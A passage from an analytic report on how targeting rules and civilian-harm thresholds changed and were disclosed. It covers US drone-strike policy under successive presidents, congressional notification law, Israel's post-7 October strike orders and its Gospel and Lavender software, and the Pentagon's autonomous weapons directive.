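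The later rules kept the near certainty standard for non-combatants but let agencies propose variations from it, so a reader who compared only the sentence stating that standard in the two documents would have missed the change. The ACLU says in its complaint that the rules permitted a looser standard for adult civilian men. The standard for deciding whether the target was present is blacked out, but the complaint cites reports that it fell from near certainty to "reasonable certainty".

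Reporting requirements also became looser. Agencies now had 14 days after an operation or campaign to report to the White House, whereas Obama's 2013 guidance had required preliminary information within 48 hours of a strike. Each proposal was to contain its own provisions for notifying Congress, replacing the 2013 guidance's fixed list of events that required notification.

The ACLU says in its complaint that the administration more than tripled the number of strikes in Yemen and Somalia with these rules in place. But its figures cover Trump's first year in office, and the administration adopted the rules about nine months into that year, so they cannot explain most of the increase.

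### Biden's interim limits and his policy of 2022

President Biden issued interim guidance on 20 January 2021, his first day in office, and clarified it on 19 February. According to the White House's *Unclassified Annex Notification on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2021), the guidance was meant to give the president "full visibility on proposed significant actions" while officials reviewed the authority that his predecessor had delegated. The notification did not identify who could now approve a strike or give any standard of certainty about civilians. But press reports cited in the ACLU's complaint said that strikes outside war zones again needed White House approval.

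A permanent policy, the White House's *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations*, followed in October 2022. It required the president to approve each country's plan and each named target. A senior defence official later told CBS News that Biden's policies were carbon copies of those from Obama's second term. They were stricter about approving named targets, however, since Obama's guidance had let the head of an agency approve a name when everyone agreed. The memorandum required near certainty that the target belonged to an approved group and that no non-combatant would be hurt. An agency that could not meet the criteria, or that wanted to strike someone not on the list of approved targets, had to ask the president for a variance unless the country plan already contained one. Censors appear to have removed the definition of near certainty.

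The policy applied in every country except Iraq and Syria, according to *Biden Administration Declassifies Two Counterterrorism Memorandums* (Kokotakis, 2023). Even where it applied, it did not cover strikes made under existing authority to defend Americans, or foreign partners who were under attack or faced an imminent one. In February 2023 US Africa Command, which runs American operations on most of the continent, reported a "collective self-defense strike" against al-Shabaab fighters near Galcad in Somalia. The regional command typically authorises such strikes itself, according to CBS News. Whether a strike in Somalia needed the president's approval therefore depended partly on whether officers classed it as defensive.

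Biden's policy exempted action in defence of foreign partner forces, but a footnote in the 2017 rules had already done so. The ACLU objected to the exception in Biden's policy and called the theory behind it novel.

### The loosening of 2025

President Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum on 30 January 2025 and reinstated his 2017 rules. The White House made this date public about a year later in its annual report to Congress, the *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026).

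The change publicly reported at the time was a directive from the new defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, who signed it in February at a meeting in Germany with the leaders of US Africa Command. Officials told CBS News on condition of anonymity that it gave commanders more freedom to choose targets and widened the range of people they could strike. The story came out on a Thursday, according to L'Orient Today's *Trump quietly rolls back restrictions for US military airstrikes* (2025). The next day, 28 February, Hegseth shared it on X with the comment "Correct." When Lamothe of the Washington Post asked for more information, the Pentagon pointed to that post and gave no further details.

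In Air Force Times' *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes* (2025), an unnamed official said the rules were eased because military leaders felt that the Biden White House had been too involved in approving strikes, which slowed the response to targets that might soon disappear. The senior defence official who spoke to CBS News acknowledged that while groups might weaken faster, the risk of flawed decisions and civilian deaths would rise.

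The near-certainty standard for non-combatants should still have applied, because it is in the rules that Trump reinstated. Outsiders cannot confirm this without Hegseth's directive, which the Pentagon has not published. CBS News could not establish whether other regional commands had received the same instructions. The White House's later report does not mention the directive, so it is also unclear exactly how the directive relates to the president's decision.

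### When each change became public

| Rules | Date signed | Public learned of the change | Text released | Route | Disclosure lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obama's guidance | 22 May 2013 | 23 May 2013 | 5 August 2016, redacted | Fact sheet, then lawsuit | 1 day; more than 3 years for the text |
| Trump's rules | October 2017, exact day unconfirmed | By 30 October 2017 | 30 April 2021, redacted | Press report, then lawsuits | Less than a month; about 3½ years for the text |
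| Biden's interim limits | 20 January 2021, clarified 19 February | By 4 April 2021 | No known release | Notice to Congress, posted online; press reports | At most 74 days |
| Biden's policy | October 2022, by the 7th | 7 October 2022 | 30 June 2023, redacted | Unnamed official to the press, then lawsuits | Less than a week; nearly 9 months for the text |
| Return to Trump's rules | 30 January 2025; Hegseth's directive in February | 27 February 2025 | 2017 text already public; no known release of the directive | Leak, which Hegseth confirmed | 28 days; about a year for the official account |

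The first lag is short because the Obama administration published an outline. Its White House fact sheet gave "certain key elements" of the new standards and stated that senior officials had already briefed Congress. The fact sheet included the near-certainty standards, so the public immediately knew the main protection for civilians, but it knew far less about who approved what until the full document came out.

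The texts became public through the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records. Agencies normally have twenty working days to respond, or thirty in unusual circumstances. A requester who gets no answer can sue. Savage, who has pursued many such cases for the New York Times, writes that the law rarely works without a lawsuit.

The ACLU sued over the targeted killing programme in March 2015, and the government released Obama's guidance in August 2016, according to the ACLU's page on the *Presidential Policy Guidance* (2016). The ACLU requested Trump's rules on 30 October 2017 and sued for them on 21 December, but the government refused to acknowledge that they existed. In September 2020 a federal court ruled that the government could not keep their existence secret, according to the ACLU. The Biden administration released the text in April 2021, after suspending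 the rules.

The Biden administration was also slow to disclose its own policy. The ACLU requested it on 8 December 2022. The Pentagon declined to expedite the request. The CIA agreed to expedite it but had produced nothing by the time the ACLU sued on 8 March 2023. The New York Times had sued separately. An official approved partial declassification on 29 June, and the newspaper received the document the next day.

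The Obama and Biden rules both became public while they were still in force. The released texts had redactions, including in parts of the approval process, but still showed the standard for civilian harm and much of the chain of approval. The lawsuits succeeded partly because someone had already reported that a particular document existed, since requesters who have never heard of a change have little idea what to ask for.

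### The duty to tell Congress

Section 1264 of the defence act passed in December 2017 (50 U.S.C. 1549) requires the president to report to Congress on the "legal and policy frameworks" for using military force. As amended in 2019, the U.S. Code's *Report on and notice of changes* (2019) requires the president to submit a report by 1 March each year and to notify Congress of any change to the frameworks within 30 days. Both the reports and the notices go to the armed services, appropriations, foreign affairs and intelligence committees of each chamber.

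A notice must describe the change and give the legal, factual and policy justification for it. The annual report must justify every change from the previous year. It must also list the groups that the president may attack under the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force, which Congress passed after the September 11 attacks, and give the criteria for deciding whether someone is a lawful target.

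The annual report and the 30-day notices must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. The unclassified part of the annual report must include each change and its justification, and the president must publish that part at the same time as he submits the report. The law does not expressly require him to publish the 30-day notices. Congress can therefore receive a notice that the public does not see until the next annual report.

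The statute also does not define "legal and policy frameworks". The phrase plainly covers a new presidential policy. It less clearly covers a general's decision to raise a field commander's casualty threshold, and even less clearly covers an update to targeting software. Congress later wrote a separate notification requirement for changes to the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons.

Trump submitted the first report on 12 March 2018, the legal deadline at the time, according to the White House's *Unclassified Annex Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2021). His next one was due on 1 March 2020 but arrived on 16 October. Biden met the 1 March deadline in 2021 and 2022, according to a later White House report.

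The notices have varied more in content than in timing. The public version of one from Trump's first term is a single sentence in which Trump transmits notice of "a change" without identifying it. Biden's notice of the interim limits gave the dates and a reason. It reached Congress on 19 February 2021, 30 days after his first order.

Biden told Congress more than the public about the 2022 policy. His *Letter to Certain Congressional Committees* (2022) enclosed the entire memorandum in a classified annex. In the public *Notification of a Change to the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2022), which was about a page long, the White House promised "rigorous standards and procedures" but omitted the near certainty standard and the president's role in approving names. Newspapers had already reported much of the policy.

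The notice also omitted the signing date, so a reader who had only the notice could not have known that it might have missed the deadline. The New York Times reported on 7 October that Biden had signed the policy, and the notice is dated 15 November, at least 39 days later. The White House could have argued that the change had not yet taken full effect, because the memorandum revoked Trump's rules only when officials adopted the new country plans, but the notice does not include that argument.

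In the White House's *Letters to Certain Congressional Committees Providing Notice of Changes* (2023), dated 21 December, Biden reported changes related to operations against militias aligned with Iran. The public letter gave no details and referred to a classified annex. It came 30 days after American strikes on such groups in Iraq on 21 November, which may have started the notice period.

The deadline for notice of the return to the 2017 rules was 1 March 2025. The White House's 2026 report does not mention a notice, whereas Biden's reports for 2020 and 2022 each cited one. This does not prove that Trump failed to send a notice. The report is more clearly defective in giving no reason for rescinding Biden's policy, which it announces in two sentences. The law requires the unclassified report to justify each change.

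### The boat strikes

On 2 September 2025 American forces attacked a boat in the Caribbean that Trump said was carrying drugs and 11 members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. Two more strikes followed that month. The three attacks killed all 17 people aboard, according to *Trump ‘determined’ the US is now in a war with drug cartels* (2025), a New York Times story in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald.

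Around 1 October, the administration declared in a confidential notice to several congressional committees that the United States was in an "armed conflict" with drug cartels and that suspected smugglers for them were "unlawful combatants". This was a large claim about targeting authority, because in an armed conflict forces may kill enemy fighters for their role in the enemy's forces without first trying to arrest them. Independent legal experts told Good Morning America (2025) that smugglers should be treated as suspects in ordinary law enforcement, who have a right to due process.

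The public learned of this determination because reporters obtained the notice. Fadel and Lucas (2025) reported for NPR that the notice did not specify the cartels. One official on Capitol Hill complained of a "secret war against secret enemies". The White House told Fox News that the notice followed a strike on 15 September and conveyed no new information (*Trump admin tells Congress it determined US engaged*).

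Whether section 1264 required a notice depends on whether attacking a new kind of enemy changes the "framework" for using force. Biden's White House appears to have thought it does, because it sent a notice about operations against the Iranian-aligned militias. On that reading, Trump's deadline was 2 October. The confidential notice arrived just in time but seems to have been a different document. Townhall (2025), a conservative news site, identified it as a "1230 report", which another section of defence law requires after certain incidents. A section 1264 notice would also have had to be unclassified, apart from any annex.

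The White House's 2026 annual report was the administration's next chance to set out the change openly, but it devotes only one paragraph to the strikes. It justifies them as self-defence under the president's constitutional powers and describes the targets as drug trafficking organisations "designated as terrorist organizations". It does not repeat the determination that the country is in an armed conflict, and it names no cartel. The report did not have to name any, because the list of enemies required by law covers only groups targeted under the 2001 authorisation. A president who relies on his constitutional powers instead can start a campaign against new groups and still truthfully report "no change" to the list.

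The report also calls the 2017 rules the policy framework for American strikes on terrorists, but does not specify whether they govern the boat strikes. If they do, commanders need near certainty that no non-combatant will die. Otherwise, there is no publicly stated standard for how certain commanders must be about who is aboard.

Congress had trouble obtaining the orders themselves. Just Security reported that senators of both parties questioned the legal case at a closed meeting on 1 October, and that some urged officials to devise a stronger one. Roger Wicker and Jack Reed, the leading Republican and Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, wrote privately to Hegseth asking for copies of the strike orders, and later made their request public. They cited a different provision, section 1067 of the 2025 defence act.

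The administration has been much more open about the strikes than about the rules. It posts a video and a death toll on social media after each attack. By 21 June 2026, Just Security's *Timeline of Boat Strikes and Related Actions* had counted 66 strikes and 215 people killed, including those missing and presumed dead. But *Killing Spree*, a study by the Washington Office on Latin America, a human rights group, found that nearly everything else about the operation remained secret, including its mission and the reasons for choosing lethal force over ordinary policing at sea. The videos are edited, and The New York Times has sued for the full recordings of several attacks, including the first. The government says the unreleased footage is classified.

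It is not publicly clear who approves each strike. According to the White House's report, Trump ordered the strikes. But every strike announcement in Just Security's timeline since 11 April 2026, and one in February, says that the attack was carried out at the direction of General Francis Donovan, the head of US Southern Command. Most of the earlier announcements from 2026 named only the task force. The change in wording may be stylistic, or it may mean that Trump has delegated the authority to approve strikes to Donovan.

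## Israel's strike orders and target-generating software in Gaza

On 7 October 2023 gunmen led by Hamas, the Islamist group that ruled Gaza, killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted around 250. By early afternoon the Israeli army (the Israel Defense Forces, or IDF) had changed its rules for approving air strikes. Within weeks its officers were also relying more on software that proposed buildings and people to attack. The army talked openly about some of this software, but it did not publish the new strike rules or the terms on which officers could act on the software's suggestions. Journalists learned about these rules and terms from anonymous soldiers and from military documents.

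### The order of 7 October 2023

The New York Times described the new rules on 26 December 2024. Its reporters had reviewed dozens of military documents and interviewed more than 100 soldiers and others, including over 25 people involved in approving strikes. According to *IDF changed rules of engagement shortly after October 7 attack, report claims*, a summary of the investigation by the Israeli news site Ynet, the army's senior command issued the main order at 1 p.m. on the day of the attack.

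The order gave mid-ranking officers the authority to strike thousands of locations in Gaza, a power that senior commanders had usually kept. These officers could also attack low-ranking members of Hamas, whom the army had not treated as important targets in earlier operations. They were allowed to put up to 20 civilians at risk in each strike. Previously, officers had approved most strikes only after determining that no civilian would be hurt. They sometimes accepted up to five civilian casualties, and rarely ten or more.

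Like the Pentagon's delegation in Iraq and Syria, the order reassigned authority based on expected harm and type of target. But it went further, letting a mid-ranking Israeli officer risk killing 20 civilians without seeking approval. Gersten, the American general, had phoned his superior for permission to risk killing 15.

A senior officer told the Times that the army believed Israel faced an existential threat. Gunmen were still inside the country, and commanders feared that Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia, would invade from the north. They wanted thousands of strikes in a short time, so they had to spread the work of approving them among more people.

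At 10:50 p.m. on 8 October the command issued a second order, which allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. Military sources told the Times that this was a precaution to limit the number of strikes. Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point, argued that mid-level officers might have read it as a quota.

The daily cap limited total harm, which a per-strike threshold cannot do. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a November 2023 investigation, cites the army's own count of 2,687 targets bombed in the first five days, or about 540 a day. At that pace, officers could have kept to the cap only if each strike endangered fewer than one civilian on average. They may have expected no civilians at most targets, underestimated how many were there, or gone over the cap. The command removed the cap after two days, and officers could then approve as many strikes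 as they considered lawful.

Senior officers also approved some attacks on Hamas leaders knowing that each could endanger more than 100 civilians. From November 2023 the army tightened its procedures and halved the number of civilians that officers were allowed to endanger in a strike on a low-priority target. According to JTA's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7*, the official tolerance for civilian casualties was still higher at the end of 2024 than before the war.

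In a 700-word reply to the Times, the army confirmed that the rules for approving strikes had changed after 7 October and insisted that its methods had always been lawful. It attributed the change to the scale of the attack, Hamas's use of civilians as human shields and the group's tunnels.

### What the Gospel did

The army keeps a "target bank", a set of files on places it may attack. According to the Times, the army's bombing used up the pre-war bank within days. The Gospel ("Habsora" in Hebrew), software for refilling the bank, mainly proposes buildings as targets.

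The Gospel predates the Gaza war that began in 2023. *Investigation Uncovers Decade-Long Use of Israel's Secretive AI System in Gaza Attacks* (Abo Marq, 2025) relays a Washington Post report that Israel spent more than ten years developing what the newspaper called an "AI factory". The army set up a unit in 2019 to produce targets with AI. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, told Ynet in 2023 that intelligence staff had once produced perhaps 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the new machine produced 100 a day in the May 2021 war.

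+972 Magazine, run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, interviewed seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence services about the Gospel, the army's target-generating software. They described the process roughly as follows. The Gospel combines far more data than analysts could read, which the Times says includes phone calls, satellite images and the locations of mobile phones. It then recommends sites to bomb, including the homes of suspected militants. Staff work through a checklist, and a person looks over each target before the attack but doesn't have to spend long on it. One source who had worked in the new unit said the army judged its staff by how many targets they produced.

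Five of the sources said that each file on a private home gives the number of civilians who may die in an attack. Commanders use that number to release targets in batches. One source said that a general directive called "Collateral Damage 5" lets officers attack every target whose file lists five or fewer. A security official who had worked on earlier operations said that attacking a home whose file listed five used to require further approval, which was given only if a senior commander was known to live there.

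This number connects the software to the army's orders. If commanders raise the general limit from 5 to 20, every file marked between 6 and 20 immediately becomes available to strike, even though the Gospel has not changed and nobody has reassessed those homes.

*Israel's Targeting AI*, an early commentary from RUSI, a British defence research institute, judged it unlikely that the army was using anything as sophisticated and autonomous as the press described. But the officers' account does not require much sophistication, since a program that cross-references phone records with addresses and fills in a form could still speed up target production enormously.

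### What Lavender did

Lavender, which marks people, became public on 3 April 2024 in +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024). The report relies on six intelligence officers who served in the war and had worked with such systems. They described these steps:

1. Engineers trained the program on data about known members of the military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, a smaller militant group. It learned which characteristics they shared.
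2. The program gave almost every one of Gaza's 2.3 million residents a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant.
3. The army set the score above which it treated a person as a target. This was the program's operating threshold.
4. An officer checked that the person was a man, usually by listening to a voice, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings.
5. Officers entered the name in tracking software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", which alerted them when the person entered his family's home.
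6. Officers compared the expected number of civilian deaths with the current limit, and aircraft bombed the house, often at night.

The report does not list the characteristics that Lavender used. A 2021 book on such machines gives examples, including belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. Its author used a pen name, but +972 Magazine identified him as the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence unit.

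Before the war, analysts who wanted to mark a person for assassination had to establish that he was a senior militant, where he lived and when he was at home. Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*, citing the sources' interviews with the Guardian, adds that several people discussed each target and a legal adviser signed off. Analysts could do this for a few dozen commanders. After 7 October, the sources said, the army designated every member of Hamas's military wing as a target who could be bombed at home. A senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., said the army had not routinely tracked junior members and did not know who they were, so it turned to Lavender.

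At first, officers used the program only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of its names by hand and found that about 90% were linked to Hamas. The army then let officers adopt its lists without checking why the program had picked someone or looking at the underlying intelligence. The sources said officers were to treat the program's selections much like orders.

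Four sources said that Lavender marked some 37,000 people. B. said this was the peak and that the number changed constantly with the score the army required. On days with too few targets, officers lowered the required score, and the program sometimes then "started bringing us all kinds of civil defense personnel, police officers". Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza, although Lavender also covered Islamic Jihad.

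If the sample's 10% error rate held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them had no link to the militants. The true number could easily be higher, because a sample taken at one score is a poor guide to the error rate at a lower one. The result also depends on what the checkers counted as correct. A source who had worked with Lavender's data scientists said that they trained it partly on data about employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry, including civil defence workers, whom he did not consider militants. If the checkers used the same loose definition, they would have counted a rescue worker as a correct identification. Lavender could also identify a militant correctly when someone else had his phone. B. said most of its mistakes happened because a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or someone else, whom the army then bombed at home.

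B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, but that covers only the check that the target was a man. The strike still needed an assessment of collateral damage. The figure is also one officer's account of his own work, and Kahn and colleagues doubt press reports of such short reviews. A longer check of the same kind would have helped little, because an officer cannot tell from a man's voice whether he belongs to Hamas.

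The sources differed on how many civilians officers were allowed to kill along with a junior militant. One said up to 20 and another up to 15. B. recalled a limit of 15 in the first week that fell to five and later rose again. He said officers hardly counted the people in a house that first week because they could not tell who was home. The army several times approved killing more than 100 civilians in a strike on a battalion or brigade commander.

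### What the army confirmed and what it denied

The Israeli army publicly promoted the Gospel. On 2 November 2023, it announced that the program "enables the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace" while causing minimal harm to non-combatants. In December, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), it claimed that the Gospel helped it rapidly identify enemy combatants and equipment.

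The IDF's tone changed when the reports about Lavender came out. In a statement to the Guardian, which The Washington Times (2024) reported on 3 April, the IDF denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether a person is one. It said the system was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It added that army directives require analysts to examine each target independently and commanders to weigh the military advantage against the expected civilian harm. UPI (2024) reported that a spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, defended the software again on 7 April.

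The first denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by the head of Unit 8200's artificial intelligence centre, who was introduced as "Col. Yoav". He described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said it had identified Hamas missile squad commanders in the 2021 war. He explained that his team ranked the results and chose a threshold, and insisted that people make the final decisions. The army could have stopped using the tool before October 2023, or it might not consider ranking people the same as identifying them, but it mentioned neither possibility in its statement.

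Who had the authority depends on what an officer must do before a person listed by Lavender becomes a target, even if Lavender is called a database. A database can hold a score for every resident, and an officer can query it for everyone above 80. If an analyst must then build an independent case, as the army maintains, the analyst decides and Lavender is a decision-support system in practice as well as in name. If the analyst only confirms that the target is a man, the training data and the chosen score largely determine who is treated as a militant, and the officer who approves the strike decides only whether the number of civilians is acceptable. Both accounts could be accurate, because the army described what its directives require and the soldiers described what they did.

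Readers could also misunderstand the army's remark, in the same statement, that its policy "did not change during the course of the war". The remark concerns the legal rule that members of an armed group are lawful targets, not who may approve a strike or how many civilians it may endanger. Nearly nine months later, the army confirmed to the Times that the approval rules had changed. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the army did not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

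The army also denied that it assessed civilian harm by category. But +972 Magazine's sources said that, for junior militants, any strike under the limit of 20 could go ahead without anyone judging whether the harm would be excessive. The limit alone would not contradict the army's denial, since officers must still make that judgement for each strike under it.

### How much the soldiers' accounts can bear

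Nobody outside the army has been able to inspect either program. Fortune (2024) could not verify the unnamed sources' claims. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four of the army's digital tools but could not document when and where the army used them. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that fully checking the claims would require access to the systems, though it suggests that the evidence points more to gains in speed than in accuracy.

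Yuval Abraham, who reported both investigations, explained his methods in *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, a +972 Magazine podcast from late 2025. When he has only testimony, he wants at least three people to confirm a claim and often waits for four or five. Some of his sources feel guilty about what they saw. Others, as he also told GIJN's *+972 and Local Call*, think everything the army did was justified and talk about it freely. An officer in the second group has less reason to invent wrongdoing, although he may exaggerate how well the system worked. B. seems to have partly fit both groups. He criticised the policy, but he also trusted a statistical program more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

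Abraham is not neutral. He calls the war a genocide and chooses material that exposes war crimes. By law, he must submit articles on security matters to Israel's military censor before publication. A military officer goes through the text with an editor over the phone and orders deletions, which the magazine may not disclose. The censor checks for damage to security, not accuracy, so approval does not mean a story is true. Readers cannot tell what was deleted, and the deletions may include details that would have supported the army's version.

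The Times investigation provides the best check on his reporting because it drew on documents as well as interviews. It confirmed the limit of 20 civilians and the approval of attacks on leaders that could endanger more than 100. Ynet's summary of the findings gives less support to his account of Lavender. It describes Lavender only as one of several databases with the phone numbers and addresses of suspected militants, which is close to the army's description, and does not mention scores. Six officers told the Times that these databases sometimes held outdated information, which could lead officers to mistake civilians for militants. The casualty threshold is therefore much better established than the scoring or the 20-second check.

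Abraham's sources also disagree about how long the practice lasted. An officer called E. said the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after the first week or two, mainly to save bombs. Another said the lists grew to tens of thousands of people a few weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza, and Abraham has spoken of the practice lasting many months. If E. is right, the army approved the wholesale use of Lavender's lists just as this kind of bombing was ending, and Lavender can account for far fewer deaths than the headlines suggested.

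### Separating the order from the software

The two reports together describe several changes, which became public at very different speeds.

| Change | Took effect | Became public | Route | Disclosure lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher civilian casualty threshold | 7 October 2023 | Loosening reported 30 November 2023; figures of 15 and 20 on 3 April 2024 | Anonymous soldiers | 54 days; about 6 months for the figures |
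| Approval by mid-ranking officers | 7 October 2023 | 26 December 2024 | Documents and interviews | More than 14 months |
| Cap of 500 civilians a day | 8 October 2023; lifted two days later | 26 December 2024 | Documents and interviews | More than 14 months |
| Fewer warning strikes on roofs | After 7 October 2023 | By 30 November 2023 | The air force's chief of staff told reporters | At most 54 days |
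| Wholesale use of Lavender's lists | About two weeks into the war | 3 April 2024 | Anonymous soldiers | About 5½ months |

The army did disclose a change to its warning strikes. Before the war, it often fired a small munition at a roof so that residents would leave before the main attack. Omer Tishler, the air force's chief of staff, told reporters that it no longer did so "where there is an enemy". Residents had an obvious interest in knowing about the change, which is simple enough to explain in one sentence.

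One strike shows the effect the new rules could have with hardly any help from software. In 2014 the army attacked the house of Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior member of Islamic Jihad. It first phoned the neighbours and fired a warning strike, and everyone left unharmed, including al-Najjar. On 10 October 2023 it bombed a house he was visiting, without warning, and killed him and 20 members of his extended family, including a two-month-old baby. The army had known who he was for at least nine years, and Lavender's lists did not yet have general approval. The difference came from how much civilian harm commanders were willing to accept, although nobody has published the casualty estimate for the 2023 strike.

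The pace of the bombing also suggests that Lavender did not cause the initial surge. The army hit about 540 targets a day in the first five days. By 10 November it had hit 15,000, an average of about 410 a day over the following month. Half of the early targets were what the army called power targets, such as residential towers and government offices. The software more plausibly let the army keep up a high pace after it had used up its old target files. This comparison doesn't fully isolate the software's effect, because the Gospel may have produced many of those files before the war.

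The May 2021 war is a rough test of the opposite case, because the army had target-generating software but not the October 2023 order. It struck 1,500 targets in 11 days, or about 136 a day, which was within the range of earlier wars. So the software did not by itself produce bombing on the scale of 2023. But the 2021 war was short and had limited aims, so Israeli commanders might not have wanted more strikes even if they had been allowed to make them.

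Some choices, such as lowering Lavender's required score on a slow day, expanded the bombing without any new order about civilian casualties. The tracking programs also let junior staff add people to be tracked, a power that no published account of the October order mentions. One source told +972 Magazine that he once added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. "In retrospect, it seems like a serious decision I made," he said, adding that such decisions were not made at high levels.

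For a typical strike on a junior militant at home, nobody can divide the responsibility in this way. A., another of the magazine's sources, gave the example of a house with one suspected militant and ten civilians inside. Without Lavender, the army would probably not have known the man's name. Without the decision to target every member of the military wing, it would not have bombed his home. Under the pre-war threshold, an officer would almost certainly have refused to kill ten people for him, and without tracking software the pilot might have hit the house while he was out. The strike depended on all four changes, so it makes no sense to attribute some of the deaths to the order and the rest to the software.

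According to the Times, officers often estimated casualties with a simple model based on mobile phone activity across a wide area, instead of tracking the people in a particular building as they had in earlier operations. In a hypothetical case, three-quarters of a district's phones have left after an evacuation order, so the model lowers its estimate for a house from its usual 12 people to three. If the family has stayed and taken in relatives, 25 people may be inside, and a strike that appears well within the limit of 20 could exceed it.

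Death counts cannot resolve this either. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* describes how the Times used the group's data, including 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people, to show the effect of the new policy. The death tolls are consistent with a threshold of 20, but they cannot be used to determine how many deaths officers expected or how they found each target. Only the army's files could link a strike to the threshold, casualty estimate and Lavender score behind it.

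### Disclosures and inquiries since 2025

In 2025 +972 Magazine, its Hebrew sister site Local Call and the Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had stored a huge collection of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's commercial cloud, and that the army used the calls to plan air strikes. Microsoft looked into the report, confirmed it and cut off the unit's access to the technology, according to Abraham's podcast interview. The company had no role in approving strikes, but it could withhold a service that helped supply the targets. Abraham said Israeli media were sceptical at first but paid attention once Microsoft acted. Much of their coverage of Lavender had treated it as an achievement of Israeli technology.

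The army has disclosed more about its approval rules when soldiers broke them. After a strike on Nasser Hospital in Khan Younis in August 2025, the army's initial inquiry found that infantry had fired at what they believed was a Hamas surveillance camera. Ynet's *IDF probe finds troops acted without authorization in Gaza hospital strike* reports that the chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, ordered a closer look at gaps in the approval process. He said forces may attack a hospital only with approval from the high command or after extensive precautions, and never with unguided fire.

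PBS reported that the military opened criminal investigations in August 2026 into the killings of Hind Rajab, a young girl who died in Gaza City in January 2024, and of Palestinian paramedics. It decided against criminal action over the deaths of four Doctors Without Borders staff in two earlier incidents. An analysis by the Israeli rights group Yesh Din, cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that only 0.17% of the military investigations from three Gaza operations between 2014 and 2022 led to prosecution. Such investigations are meant to identify soldiers who broke the rules, so they are poorly suited to examining a strike that the October order allowed.

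International courts could examine the policy itself. South Africa has accused Israel of genocide at the International Court of Justice, and the International Criminal Court has brought charges against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. Israel rejects both. Abraham expects Israel's lawyers to argue that every strike had a military objective. To test that defence against a particular strike, judges would need the target file, the estimate of civilian deaths and the limit in force that day. If the name came from Lavender, they would also need the man's score, the score the army required at the time and the version of the program that produced it.

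## The Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive and the duty to tell Congress

The Pentagon has published its policy on autonomous weapons since 2012, when Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter signed Directive 3000.09. Kathleen Hicks, a later deputy secretary, reissued it in January 2023. Congress has since passed three laws that require the Pentagon to tell the House and Senate defence committees about changes to the directive, waivers of its rules and the autonomous weapons it has approved.

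These rules cover only weapons, so they leave out a program like Lavender. If American forces adopted such a program and later lowered the score at which it marked someone as a target, none of the three laws would require the Pentagon to report either step.

### What counts as human judgment

The directive's central rule is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". (A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected.) The current published text, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), does not define "appropriate". According to a 2018 US government paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the term is flexible, and the right level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even the functions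 of a single weapon.

Commanders can exercise human judgment without controlling each shot. The Congressional Research Service explains that such judgment can mean deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to destroy any missile launcher it finds inside a ten-kilometre square during the next two hours. The drone picks the particular launcher, and nobody looks at it before the drone fires. The Pentagon could still consider the commander's choice of area, period and type of target sufficient judgment. If the drone could not finish within the intended time and area, it would have to stop or ask an operator before continuing.

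American policy does not prohibit weapons like this drone, but most of them need permission from senior officials. Some news reports have wrongly claimed that the policy bans them.

### Which weapons need senior approval

Three officials must approve such a weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check, among other things, that the way it selects targets accounts for the risk to everything that is not a target. The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. At that stage, the officials check that the weapon has been tested under realistic conditions. Lawyers review it at both stages.

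Four groups of weapons are exempt from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, and that target only equipment;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, and that target only equipment;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming, against equipment.

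Scharre (2023) points out in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that "equipment" includes aircraft. An air defence system like the Patriot can therefore qualify for an exemption when it defends a base in automatic mode, even though an aircraft it misidentifies may have a crew. Scharre led the group that drafted the 2012 directive and now works at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

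The first exemption depends on whether an operator has selected an individual target or a "specific target group", which the 2023 text defines as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A missile fired at one formation is semi-autonomous even if it selects which tank to hit. A drone sent to find any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because a model does not count as a specific target group. Scharre considers this definition the most significant clarification in the new text, because officials had often been confused about the distinction.

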